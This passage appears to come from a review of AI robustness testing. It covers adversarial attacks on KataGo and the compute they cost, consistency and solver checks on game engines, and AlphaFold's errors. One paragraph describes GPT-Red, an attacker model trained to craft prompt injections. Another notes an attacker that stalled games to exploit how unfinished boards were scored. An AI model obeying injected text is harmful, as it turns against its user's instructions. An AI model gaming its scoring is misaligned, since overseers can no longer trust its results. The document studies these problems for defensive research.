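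Both networks then faced the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each position. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.44 percent of games and ResTNet in 23.91 percent. ResTNet also won more ordinary games against older KataGo networks, 60.9 percent compared with the convolutional network's 53.6 percent, so its greater resistance to the attack did not reduce its average-case strength.

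This is good evidence that ResTNet handles those rings better. But the original attacker had learned to beat KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new one against ResTNet. They leave other attacks to future research. The vision transformer's loss rate rose from 2.5 to 78 percent when an attacker trained against it, although the second figure comes from much deeper search. ResTNet's 23.91 percent is therefore best read as the success rate of one old attack.

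KataGo has changed since these experiments. According to its training site, the first of a new series of larger networks appeared in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. Training to correct particular blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. The page lists a network released in April 2025 that probably matches or slightly beats the official networks in normal games but may lag behind them in correcting blind spots. It also lists a small network from September 2025 that seems to have been tuned to beat superhuman opponents and may be fragile in unfamiliar situations.

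KataGo's main training run had moved to transformer models by September 2026, according to its site. The win rates above cover KataGo only up to May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable the newer networks are, but the vision-transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

### The cost of the next attack

In every experiment that included a newly trained attacker, the repaired Go programs performed very differently against old and new attackers, as the table below shows. The last column includes the compute used to train all the earlier attackers that each new one built on.

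| Program | Win rate of an earlier attacker | Win rate of the new attacker | GPU-days of new training | GPU-days in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 6% (no search) | 47% (4,096 visits) | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) | 293 | 3,671 |
| After nine rounds | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) | 1,005 | 7,337 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) | 409 | 2,632 |

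A team that tested only against earlier attackers would have reported four nearly solved problems. An old attack's low score shows that the program now handles the positions that attack produces. But an attacker trained against the new program can look for other positions, and these attackers usually found them by changing the ring slightly.

The effort needed to produce a new working attack is a more useful measure, because it allows comparisons between programs that all have weaknesses and helps people decide whether to rely on one. A program that a hobbyist can break in a weekend is riskier to rely on than one that would take a large company a year to break. The 293 GPU-days spent attacking the May 2024 network would take about 37 days on eight V100s, which is within reach of a small research group.

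Someone who can download an existing attacker needs to do only the new training, while someone starting from nothing may have to do the total. The two columns can therefore rank networks differently. KataGo's May 2024 network took much less new training to attack than its May 2023 network, but slightly more training in total.

Expressing an attack's compute as a share of the compute used to train its target can also mislead. For the nine-round program the total share is 26 percent, but Tseng and colleagues count the compute used for the earlier attackers as part of that program's training. Without it the share would be 33 percent. The attack on the vision transformer took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly.

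The amount of training used to produce an attacker is only an upper limit on the amount needed. At 65,536 visits, the attacker trained against the May 2024 network won 35 percent of its games against the December 2023 network. The attacker trained specifically against the December network had won 27 percent, after almost four times as much new training. Judging by that attacker alone would therefore have overstated how hard the December network was to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the December attacker had settled by chance on a narrow form of ring that was difficult to improve.

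Training the gift attacker also took skill as well as computing. At one stage, it prolonged 59 percent of its games until they reached a move limit, possibly because scoring an unfinished board could turn a loss into a win. Tseng and colleagues had to notice this and make such games count as heavy losses before the training could continue properly. A less experienced team might have used the same amount of computing without finding the attack.

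### Reasons for hope

Over the nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114, so learning to block a known attack took about one eighteenth as much compute as finding it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. The compute used for KataGo's entire training up to May 2024 would be enough for about 69 more rounds of average size.

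Nobody knows whether 69 rounds would be enough. If the variations on the ring run out, or if the program eventually learns the general idea, the defender wins. If each repair protects only against attacks similar to those already found, the rounds could go on indefinitely. Nine rounds were too few to show which of these would happen.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that new attacks on the defended programs took more computing than the attack on the original KataGo. The computing totals in the table support this, as do the new attacks' poor results at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the original attacker won 97 percent of games against the undefended program. However, the gift attack and the bamboo-joint attack each took less computing in total than the original attack, although they worked only against shallower search.

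Finding attacks took up nearly all the computing, so a more efficient way to find them would help the defender. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single one, or using methods that aim directly for a strategy nobody can exploit. Another option is to let the program keep learning while under attack. All the attackers here trained against a frozen copy, and a program that changed after its first few strange losses would be a harder target.

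### From Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to make AI robust. Go programs are far better than people on average, unlike many other AI systems. An attacker can only make legal moves. Because the game is a contest, resisting attacks is part of playing well. The defenders also knew which attack to prepare for, and people can explain that attack to a novice. Tseng and colleagues reason that simple repairs that fail under these conditions will probably fail in messier ones.

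Go may not be so favourable, and Go programs may be unusually fragile for their strength. A Go program makes more than a hundred moves in a game, and one bad mistake can lose the game, while its opponent chooses every other move and can try again as often as it likes. Many other systems can make an occasional error without such consequences. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause of the weakness, and a system trained on varied data from many sources might not share the weakness. The KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024 were also small, with about 26 million parameters.

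The experiments in Go show that easily caused, repeatable failures can persist after several sensible repairs. Tests on other systems are needed to determine how often this happens elsewhere.

One such test involved quantum computers, which make frequent errors. They need a program called a decoder to work out from indirect measurements whether an error has damaged the result. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, Ikeda (2025) trained an attacker to make a neural-network decoder report damage where there was none, while changing as few measurement bits as possible. The attacker succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases, usually by flipping a single bit, which was nearly always the same one. After Ikeda retrained the decoder on the altered examples, the attacker's success rate fell to 16.2 percent. A new attacker then found a different bit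 to exploit, though Ikeda does not give its overall success rate.

The pattern matches the one in Go, but the decoder is a weaker example than it first appears. Ikeda assumed that the right answer stays the same after a bit changes. In error correction, a different measurement can be evidence of a different error, so some of the decoder's changed answers may have been reasonable. This may also help explain why its accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96 to 94.5 percent after retraining. With four measurement sites and two rounds, the decoder has only 256 possible inputs, so a tester could check its answer to every one without training an attacker.

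*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at OpenAI, which trained an attacking language model and several defending models together, with about as much computing as the company uses for a large stage of training its main models. The attacks were mostly prompt injections, text planted in material such as a web page to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. When trained against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a few tricks, and a varied group of defenders made it look for more. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks better than earlier models did, including on kinds of task left out of the training. In one test the attacker succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of attempts. These results are more encouraging than those in Go and suggest that scale and variety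 help. The attacker could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attempts, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so it is still unknown what training an attacker specifically against GPT-5.6 would cost. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

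## Checking game engines against logical rules and exact answers

Training an attacker took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days in most of the Go experiments. Each successful attack produced a game that the program lost, which shows that the program made a mistake but not always where. Testing single positions takes much less computation. A tester gives the engine a position and reads its evaluation and chosen move. It is hard to judge whether the answer is right, because nobody plays well enough to overrule an engine that beats every grandmaster.

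Testers can avoid this problem by looking for two answers from an engine that cannot both be right. They can also use positions whose true result is known, either from reasoning or from calculating every possibility.

### Answers that contradict each other

A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, whoever wins. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this idea into a general test. Let $f$ be the engine and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ some related inputs. If a relation $P$ holds among the inputs, then some relation $Q$ must hold among the correct answers, so a consistent engine satisfies

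$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one.

In their chess experiments, $f$ is an evaluation between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win. They used four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the result. The evaluations before and after should be equal in size and opposite in sign, since it is now the other player's turn.
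- Without pawns or castling, a chessboard has no direction, so rotating or reflecting it should leave the evaluation unchanged.
- Exchanging White's set-up with Black's gives the same game with the colours swapped, so the evaluation should again stay the same.
- An evaluation is supposed to assume best play, so playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change it. Fluri and colleagues allowed for a small drift as the game gets shorter.

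They tested Leela Chess Zero at 400 visits a move, which is enough for superhuman play. For three of the rules, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The symmetry rule requires positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 at random with four pieces on each side. For each position, they recorded the largest difference in evaluation from rotating or reflecting the board. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

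| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 | Over 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

A difference of 1 is the gap between a draw and a certain win, so Leela's evaluations nearly always agreed well enough for practical purposes. But in 0.03 percent of the 400,000 positions, or about 120, Leela's recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.5. At that rate, an engine that faced 40 middlegame positions like those tested in every game would have a gap that large about once in 80 games.

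In one failure, from a master game, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning. After that move, it gave Black no chance at all. Leela's evaluation is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so the first evaluation must have been at least 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and the second cannot have been above zero. The two should have matched, so one was wrong. In this case a person can tell that it was the first by playing through the moves on a board, because the rook move gives White an opportunity to checkmate.

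The second search probably did better because Leela could use all 400 visits on White's replies to a single move. In the first search, before Black moved, it had to divide its 400 visits among all of Black's options.

More search reduces violations, but slowly. Raising the number of visits from 400 to 3,200 reduced violations of the recommended-move rule by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. On a graph with logarithmic scales, failures fell in nearly a straight line as search increased. If that trend continued, a thousandfold reduction in gaps above 0.25 would need about 2,000 times as much search, and the same reduction in gaps above 0.05 would need nearly 500,000 times as much.

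Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find serious failures. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards with the largest contradictions, combines and alters them, and repeats. With Leela at 1,600 visits, they compared 50,000 positions from this search with 50,000 random ones. Gaps above 0.75 appeared in about five of the random positions (0.01 percent) and about 45 of the algorithm's positions (0.09 percent). Two repeat runs gave 0.2 and 0.08 percent. Gaps above 0.05 were less common in the algorithm's positions than in the random ones (8.9 percent compared with 15.0 percent), because the algorithm concentrated on the worst cases. Since it makes new boards from old ones, some of the 45 failures may be variations on the same mistake.

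Engines of similar strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish 15.1, adjusting how many positions each searched per move until both were about as strong as Leela. The version with a neural network needed 81,000 positions, and the version with handwritten evaluation rules needed 4.1 million. Under colour mirroring, the neural version had gaps above 0.5 in 0.9 percent of positions, compared with 0.2 percent for the other. When the version with handwritten rules searched only 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 1.0 percent, so the deeper search, not the handwritten rules, seems to have made it more consistent. Stockfish's figures are not comparable with Leela's because Stockfish reports a win as certain much sooner.

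Passing these checks is weak evidence that an engine is right, because an engine that scored every position as a draw would satisfy all four rules. Training an engine to pass a fixed list of checks also might not help it pass others. Fluri and colleagues found a hint of this when they asked GPT-4, a language model, to forecast events. Instructing it to consider the opposite of each question cut serious contradictions between a question and its negation from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but serious contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

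### Meaningless stones on a Go board

Chess symmetries relate exactly equivalent positions. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a looser equivalence in Go. They added one or two stones that should make no difference to a position and looked for cases where the program then chose a much worse move.

They counted a stone as meaningless if adding it changed the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing, and they placed stones only inside territory that one side already held. They measured these chances with KataGo at 800 visits and made its search include the move that had been best before they added stones. An attack succeeded only if that old move was still good and the program's new choice lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

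In one example, Black can capture a group of white stones by playing near the bottom edge. After Lan and colleagues added two stones at distant points, KataGo, at 50 visits, played to save four of its own stones instead. Even an amateur can see that the capture is worth far more.

They searched 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself. With two added stones, they found at least one such mistake in every game when KataGo used 25 visits, and in 13 of the 19 games (68 percent) when it used 50. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, and a single mistake was enough for the game to count, so these percentages are not the share of positions KataGo got wrong.

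The researchers then showed 100 examples to three amateur players, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 percent of cases. The players could recognise all the program's bad moves as mistakes when it had played without search, but only 70 percent when it had searched, because search removes the crudest errors first.

As with the chess engines, the stronger program was not always the more reliable one. KataGo beats Leela Zero in more than 99 percent of games. Adding two stones could make KataGo's network badly misjudge who was winning in 94 percent of games, compared with 84 percent for Leela Zero's. KataGo's network was more reliable than Leela Zero's when tested on its choice of move.

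The main objection is that the altered games are unrealistic. A Go network receives the most recent moves as part of its input, and in training those moves are nearly always serious attempts to win. A history in which both players have just wasted a turn is therefore very unusual, and a strange output may reveal little about real play. Lan and colleagues' results support this objection, because many attacks worked only when the network relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate fell from 84 to 58 percent for one-stone attacks and from 100 to 89 percent for two-stone attacks.

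They also had no way to steer a game into these positions. An opponent can waste its own turn but cannot make KataGo waste one, so the two-stone attack is of little use to someone trying to win. The weakness matters more to people who use KataGo to analyse games between beginners, who often waste moves.

### Positions that people understand better than engines

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. People can often recognise one by reasoning about which squares each piece can reach, but an engine that mainly counts material and looks a limited number of moves ahead will keep showing a large advantage for the stronger side.

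The mathematician Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but interlocked pawns trap the queen and rooks in a corner. All three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Calculation alone takes a long time to reach this conclusion, because the rule that declares a draw applies only after each player has made 50 consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move.

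In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions of this sort, including Penrose's original, fortresses from chess books and variations of their own. Engines had to classify each as a win, a draw or a loss. Some variations were wins or losses, so an engine could not get full marks by classifying every position as a draw. The researchers also noticed that a web version of Stockfish correctly evaluated Penrose's position as a draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two, although the second bishop makes no difference to the result.

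A quickly trained copy of AlphaZero judged only 3.64 percent of the puzzle positions correctly, even with a million search visits per position. Zahavy and colleagues then trained another copy that began half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it any solutions, and it judged 96.23 percent correctly. The network could therefore represent the answers, and the first copy failed because ordinary self-play never produced such positions.

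AlphaZero learned quite specific patterns. When the researchers trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17, it got 15 right, but the two groups contained variations of the same puzzles. When they kept Penrose's original position and all its variations out of training, it got only 2 of those 17 right. A person who understands one fortress usually finds the next one easier, but AlphaZero had to learn each pattern separately, much as KataGo had to learn each new shape of ring.

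Stronger engines do better but still misjudge many positions. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 15 judged 57 percent correctly, and Crystal, a relative of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses, judged 58 percent correctly. With two minutes, Stockfish 15 dropped to 42 percent and Crystal to 54 percent. A fully trained AlphaZero with 100 million visits judged 45 percent correctly.

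Engines can also lose points in competition because of fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game from the 23rd Computer Chess Championship in which Leela Chess Zero was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish evaluated one of the positions at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means at least a 99 percent chance of winning.

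Without any search, a later Leela-style network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and a draw 76.3 percent. Monroe and Chalmers trained both this network and the one Leela used in the game, and picked the game to illustrate their networks' strengths. The game still shows that one engine can be confidently wrong for a very long time about a position that a different kind of engine evaluates correctly without search.

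Leela also has blind spots. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) discusses a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12 in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network ranked a different move higher, and Leela had still not found the checkmate after more than a million visits. Stockfish's alpha-beta search would normally find it almost instantly, so running both engines on the same position is an easy way to catch some mistakes.

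The test scores above are for engines from 2023 or earlier. Stockfish's current network was trained on Leela's evaluations, so it may have gained some of Leela's ability to recognise fortresses. AlphaZero scored 2 out of 17 on an unfamiliar pattern, which suggests that people can still compose new positions that current engines misjudge.

### Marking players against perfect play

Computers have solved some positions completely. A chess endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Its makers start from the checkmates and work backwards. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. A tester can compare an engine's evaluation of any of these positions with the table, but has to prevent the engine from consulting a tablebase itself, as Leela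 can during play.

Complete endgame tablebases give exact answers only for positions with up to seven pieces, a small part of chess. Even the eight-piece boards that Fluri and colleagues used for their symmetry test have one piece too many.

Mathematicians have also weakly solved Gardner minichess, which is played on a 5×5 board, and found that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. A weak solution shows how to get the best result from the start of the game, but does not give the right move in every position. An engine that loses from the starting position must therefore have made a mistake, but the solution cannot be used to check moves in positions it does not cover.

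Smaller games allow a complete check. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (July 2026) trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and Chomp and checked the players' moves against exact solvers.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with six rows and seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. The solver gives each position $s$ the value of its best move. If a move wins at once, its score is

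$$\sigma = \frac{43-m}{2}$$

where $m$ is the number of discs already on the board. Otherwise its score is minus the value of the resulting position for the opponent. A positive score means a forced win, zero a draw and a negative score a forced loss, and quicker wins score higher.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with all the squares below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. The solver gives each position a whole number, called its Grundy number:

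$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{\,g(s') : s' \text{ is one move away from } s\,\}$$

Here mex means the smallest whole number, starting from zero, that is missing from the set. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the position's number is 0. The poisoned square alone has the number 0, so two squares in a line have the number 1. Three squares in an L shape, with the poisoned square at the corner, can only become two squares in a line, so the L's set contains only 1 and its number is 0. Whoever has to move from the L loses, so the winning first move on a 2×2 board is to remove the bottom-right square.

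Kong and colleagues compared players trained only by self-play with players that also received hints from the solver during training. For each, they examined 60 complete self-play games and a small set of positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
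| Connect Four | With hints | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With hints | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With hints | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The last row shows that a player can seem perfect when tested only on complete games. On the 10×11 board, the player with hints made all 793 of its marked moves correctly, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions.

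The 9×10 board showed the opposite pattern, with mistakes in many games but none in the random positions. The perfect score on the random positions may be luck, since the error rate could still be as high as 8 percent after 34 correct answers out of 34.

In the games that Kong and colleagues show, self-play alone produced correct play on the square boards, 9×9 and 10×10. Square boards have a simple winning plan. The first player removes everything except the top row and the left column, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such plan works on boards with unequal sides, which may be why the same training failed there.

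These players are much weaker than KataGo or Stockfish. The Connect Four player trained by self-play usually made its first mistake on the first or second move of the game, although a researcher had solved Connect Four by 1988. Its error rate may be overstated, because the solver scores quicker wins higher, so slower wins may have counted as mistakes. But some mistakes did give up a winning position. In 117 of the 814 positions where the solver showed that the player to move was losing, that player went on to win because the opponent made such a mistake.

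### Why strong play and correct play come apart

Training reduces a network's average error over the positions that come up in self-play. If $d(x)$ is how often position $x$ comes up and $\ell(x)$ is the network's error there, training tries to minimise

$$\sum_x d(x)\,\ell(x)$$

A position that never comes up adds nothing to this sum, so nothing in training corrects a network that misjudges it.

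*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) tested an AlphaZero player on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every legal position. The player soon learned to play perfectly against a perfect opponent. Yet its value output was badly wrong in roughly 4 percent of all positions, typically predicting a loss where the player to move could force a win. The errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training.

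Search hid these errors during play, so someone who judged the network only by its games would not have noticed them. In one position, the policy output chose the winning move and the player won, even though the value output predicted a loss.

In Connect Four, Grupen and colleagues looked for neglected positions by making the trained player choose its lowest-rated move on every turn. After 100,000 games, they had found more than 50,000 different endgame positions that the network misjudged.

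Such errors matter if an opponent can steer the game to them. To be unbeatable from the start of a game, a player needs only to move correctly in every position that can arise from its own moves and any replies. Self-play, however, mostly covers positions that arise when the player also chooses the replies. An attacker can exploit errors in the positions that other replies lead to, and the Go attackers did so by building rings that KataGo would not have built against itself.

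Zhou and Riis use the game of Nim to separate the two kinds of skill. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If there is one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. Every later move removes a single counter, so neither player can change the result. Memorising that first move is enough to make this player what Zhou and Riis call a champion.

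If the same player faces a heap of two and only 99 single counters, taking the whole heap loses, and the right move is to take one counter from it. In general, the player has to know whether the number of single counters is odd or even. Choosing correctly in all such positions would make it an expert, but a player that always opens correctly never meets them and so gets no practice. In this game, that lack of practice doesn't harm the champion, because no opponent can create those positions.

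On larger Nim boards, the same kind of training fails to produce even strong players. Zhou and Riis report that their players coped with fewer than ten heaps, but that on larger boards the value output did no better than guessing. The best move in Nim depends on whether certain counts are odd or even, and changing a single counter can reverse the answer. A network that has learned most of the pattern is therefore no closer to the right answer than one that has learned none of it, and the games it generates are poor training data.

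This makes Nim an unusually hard case. In chess and Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning, so a partly trained network can improve step by step. But chess positions can contain small games of Nim. Zhou and Riis built a pawn endgame that works like Nim with heaps of three and two. Leela's network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4 percent and the winning move 20.7 percent. Search corrected the choice after examining three positions.

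One remedy is to change which positions are used in training. Grupen and colleagues tried starting each noughts-and-crosses game from a random legal position, and the serious value errors disappeared. They note that more complex games have too many positions for this to work. For those games, they used a consistency check to choose extra training examples. For each position in a game, they added the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose evaluation differed most from the original's. They also sometimes let the value output choose the moves. With both changes, the average squared error on the misjudged Connect Four endgames fell from 2.36 to 1.29 (the maximum is 4). However, those endgames came from a search against the original player. Like testing a repaired Go program against an old attack, this doesn't show whether a new search would find other errors.

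## Protein structure predictions compared with experiments

Game programs mostly fail in positions that were rare in their training. AlphaFold also learned from a limited sample, the publicly available protein structures that laboratories had measured. But it has no opponent trying to lead it away from that sample, so its hard cases are natural proteins that happen to be unusual.

### Blind tests and a use in the laboratory

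The standard test is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures (CASP, *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction*, 2026). The measured structures are still unpublished when groups submit their predictions, so no program can have trained on them.

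Before 2020, predictions in the CASP contest rarely came close to experimental quality. That year, AlphaFold 2 reached that quality for most of the proteins, according to Kovalevskiy and colleagues. In the 2024 round, assessors found no target whose overall fold was predicted incorrectly. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* calls the problem "nearly solved" for single domains, the parts of a protein that fold as separate units.

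*Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that this success applies mainly to proteins with at least distant relatives among the known structures. Even when the overall fold is right, loops and other details may be wrong. CASP also reports signs of a plateau since 2022 and lists antibodies bound to their targets as a major area of failure. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and Tianjin's national supercomputing centre came first in several categories of the 2026 round, including these immune complexes. Their system runs several prediction programs and picks the best candidates. First place is relative to the other entrants, so it doesn't show how often the winning team's predictions were right.

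Crystallographers have put predictions to a more practical test. When X-rays pass through a protein crystal, the detector records how strongly they scatter in each direction but not their phases, the relative timing of the scattered waves. Crystallographers need the phases to calculate where the atoms are, and can recover them with extra experiments. A cheaper method, molecular replacement, calculates approximate phases from a similar structure, which typically must be within about 1.5 ångströms of the correct one.

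*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaFold's predictions on 215 recent structures that researchers had solved using the extra experiments, which suggests that no known structure had been similar enough for molecular replacement. According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues' summary, molecular replacement with the predictions worked for 208 of them, or 97 percent. For 87 percent of the 215, automatic refinement then produced a model with at least half of its residues within 2 ångströms of the published structure. *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024) repeated the test on a large set of such structures, using AlphaFold 2 and other approaches, and only 3 percent remained unsolved.

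The 97 percent success rate is impressive because the structures were chosen for their difficulty. But molecular replacement also tolerates errors in the prediction. The software removes low-confidence parts of the prediction before it starts, and researchers then use the X-ray data to correct many of the remaining errors. The success rate therefore applies to predictions combined with an experiment.

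### Predictions without the help of the data

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested how good the predictions are on their own by comparing them directly with X-ray data. The team used the 102 of the same 215 proteins with the best electron density maps, which show where the atoms are in the crystal. They had computed these maps without the published structures, starting instead from AlphaFold's predictions, so any remaining bias should favour AlphaFold.

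The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or had one domain at the wrong angle. When the researchers warped each prediction to remove these large-scale differences, the correlation rose only to 0.67.

Proteins are flexible, so some of the difference between a prediction and a crystal structure may not be an error in the prediction. As a baseline, Terwilliger and colleagues took 926 pairs of published structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different ways. The table compares the positions of individual residues when one structure is superimposed on the other.

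| Comparison | Median difference | More than 2 ångströms apart |
|---|---|---|
| Two crystal forms of one protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |
| Prediction and crystal, pLDDT over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction and crystal, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction and crystal, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction and crystal, pLDDT under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The confidence score is informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But even residues with very high confidence differ from the crystal structure about twice as much as two crystal structures differ from each other, and one in ten is off by more than 2 ångströms. Most errors are small, but enormous ones are far more common than in a normal distribution, so the researchers advise against describing the errors by an average.

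Some of that one in ten comes from errors in the angle of a whole domain, which pLDDT does not measure. Side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the protein's backbone, give a more local test. Terwilliger and colleagues attached the predicted side chains to the measured backbone, so that shifts in the predicted backbone would not affect the comparison. Where pLDDT was at least 70, the predicted side chain had a different shape from the published one in 20 percent of residues and clearly contradicted the X-ray data in 7 percent. Between two crystal forms of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 percent.

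The papers describing these proteins discussed 733 residues by name, usually because they matter to the protein's function. The predicted side chains contradicted the experimental data for 7 percent of them, the same share as for other residues.

With a 10 percent error rate per residue, the chance that a region contains an error depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose a drug's binding pocket has 15 residues, all with a pLDDT above 90. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one residue was more than 2 ångströms off would be $1-0.9^{15}$, or 79 percent. If the residues were always all right or all wrong, the chance would be 10 percent. Real pockets presumably fall in between, since a displaced domain shifts all its residues together.

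The sample was also favourable because 86 percent of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36 percent across all human proteins. Proteins that crystallise well tend to have a definite structure.

### Proteins with two structures

Some proteins switch between two very different folds, for example when they bind to another molecule. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) estimate that perhaps 4 to 5 percent of proteins do this. AlphaFold usually predicts one of the two folds well and misses the other.

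*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 proteins that switch between two folds. Both folds of each protein were public before the AlphaFold 2 version used in the study was trained, and most were probably in AlphaFold 3's training data too. A protein counted as a success only if the predictions included both folds. AlphaFold 2 with ordinary settings succeeded on 11 of the 92, and AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 7. The best variant, AF-cluster, which sorts a protein's evolutionary relatives into groups and makes a separate prediction from each group, succeeded on 18.

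Together, the methods produced more than 280,000 models and succeeded on 32 proteins, or 35 percent. Even this figure overstates AlphaFold's practical success, because one good model among thousands was enough, and a user who did not already know the second fold could not have picked it out. The confidence scores made the choice harder. About 30 percent of all AF-cluster models matched neither measured fold, compared with nearly 70 percent of its highest-ranked models.

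Some of these unmatched models may show real shapes that nobody has measured. Chakravarty and colleagues checked this for PimA, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium with two stable folds and two known intermediate shapes. Of about 1,400 models, none resembled either intermediate, and 53 percent resembled none of the four known shapes.

The researchers then tested AlphaFold on seven proteins whose second fold was not in its training data. It generated roughly 280,000 more models and succeeded on one of the seven, or 14 percent, compared with 35 percent in the earlier test. This difference is weak evidence that AlphaFold had memorised the folds in its training data, because the 95 percent confidence interval for one success in seven is 0.4 to 58 percent, and five of the seven proteins are relatives of a single bacterial protein, RfaH.

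An experiment on RfaH itself is more convincing. One end of this protein forms a bundle of helices when attached to the rest, and a flat sheet when isolated. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of that end and allowed a single pass through the network. It predicted helices in all 25 models, not the sheet seen in the laboratory. Without related sequences as evolutionary evidence, AlphaFold had to rely on what it had learned in training, and its training data probably contained the complete protein with the helices.

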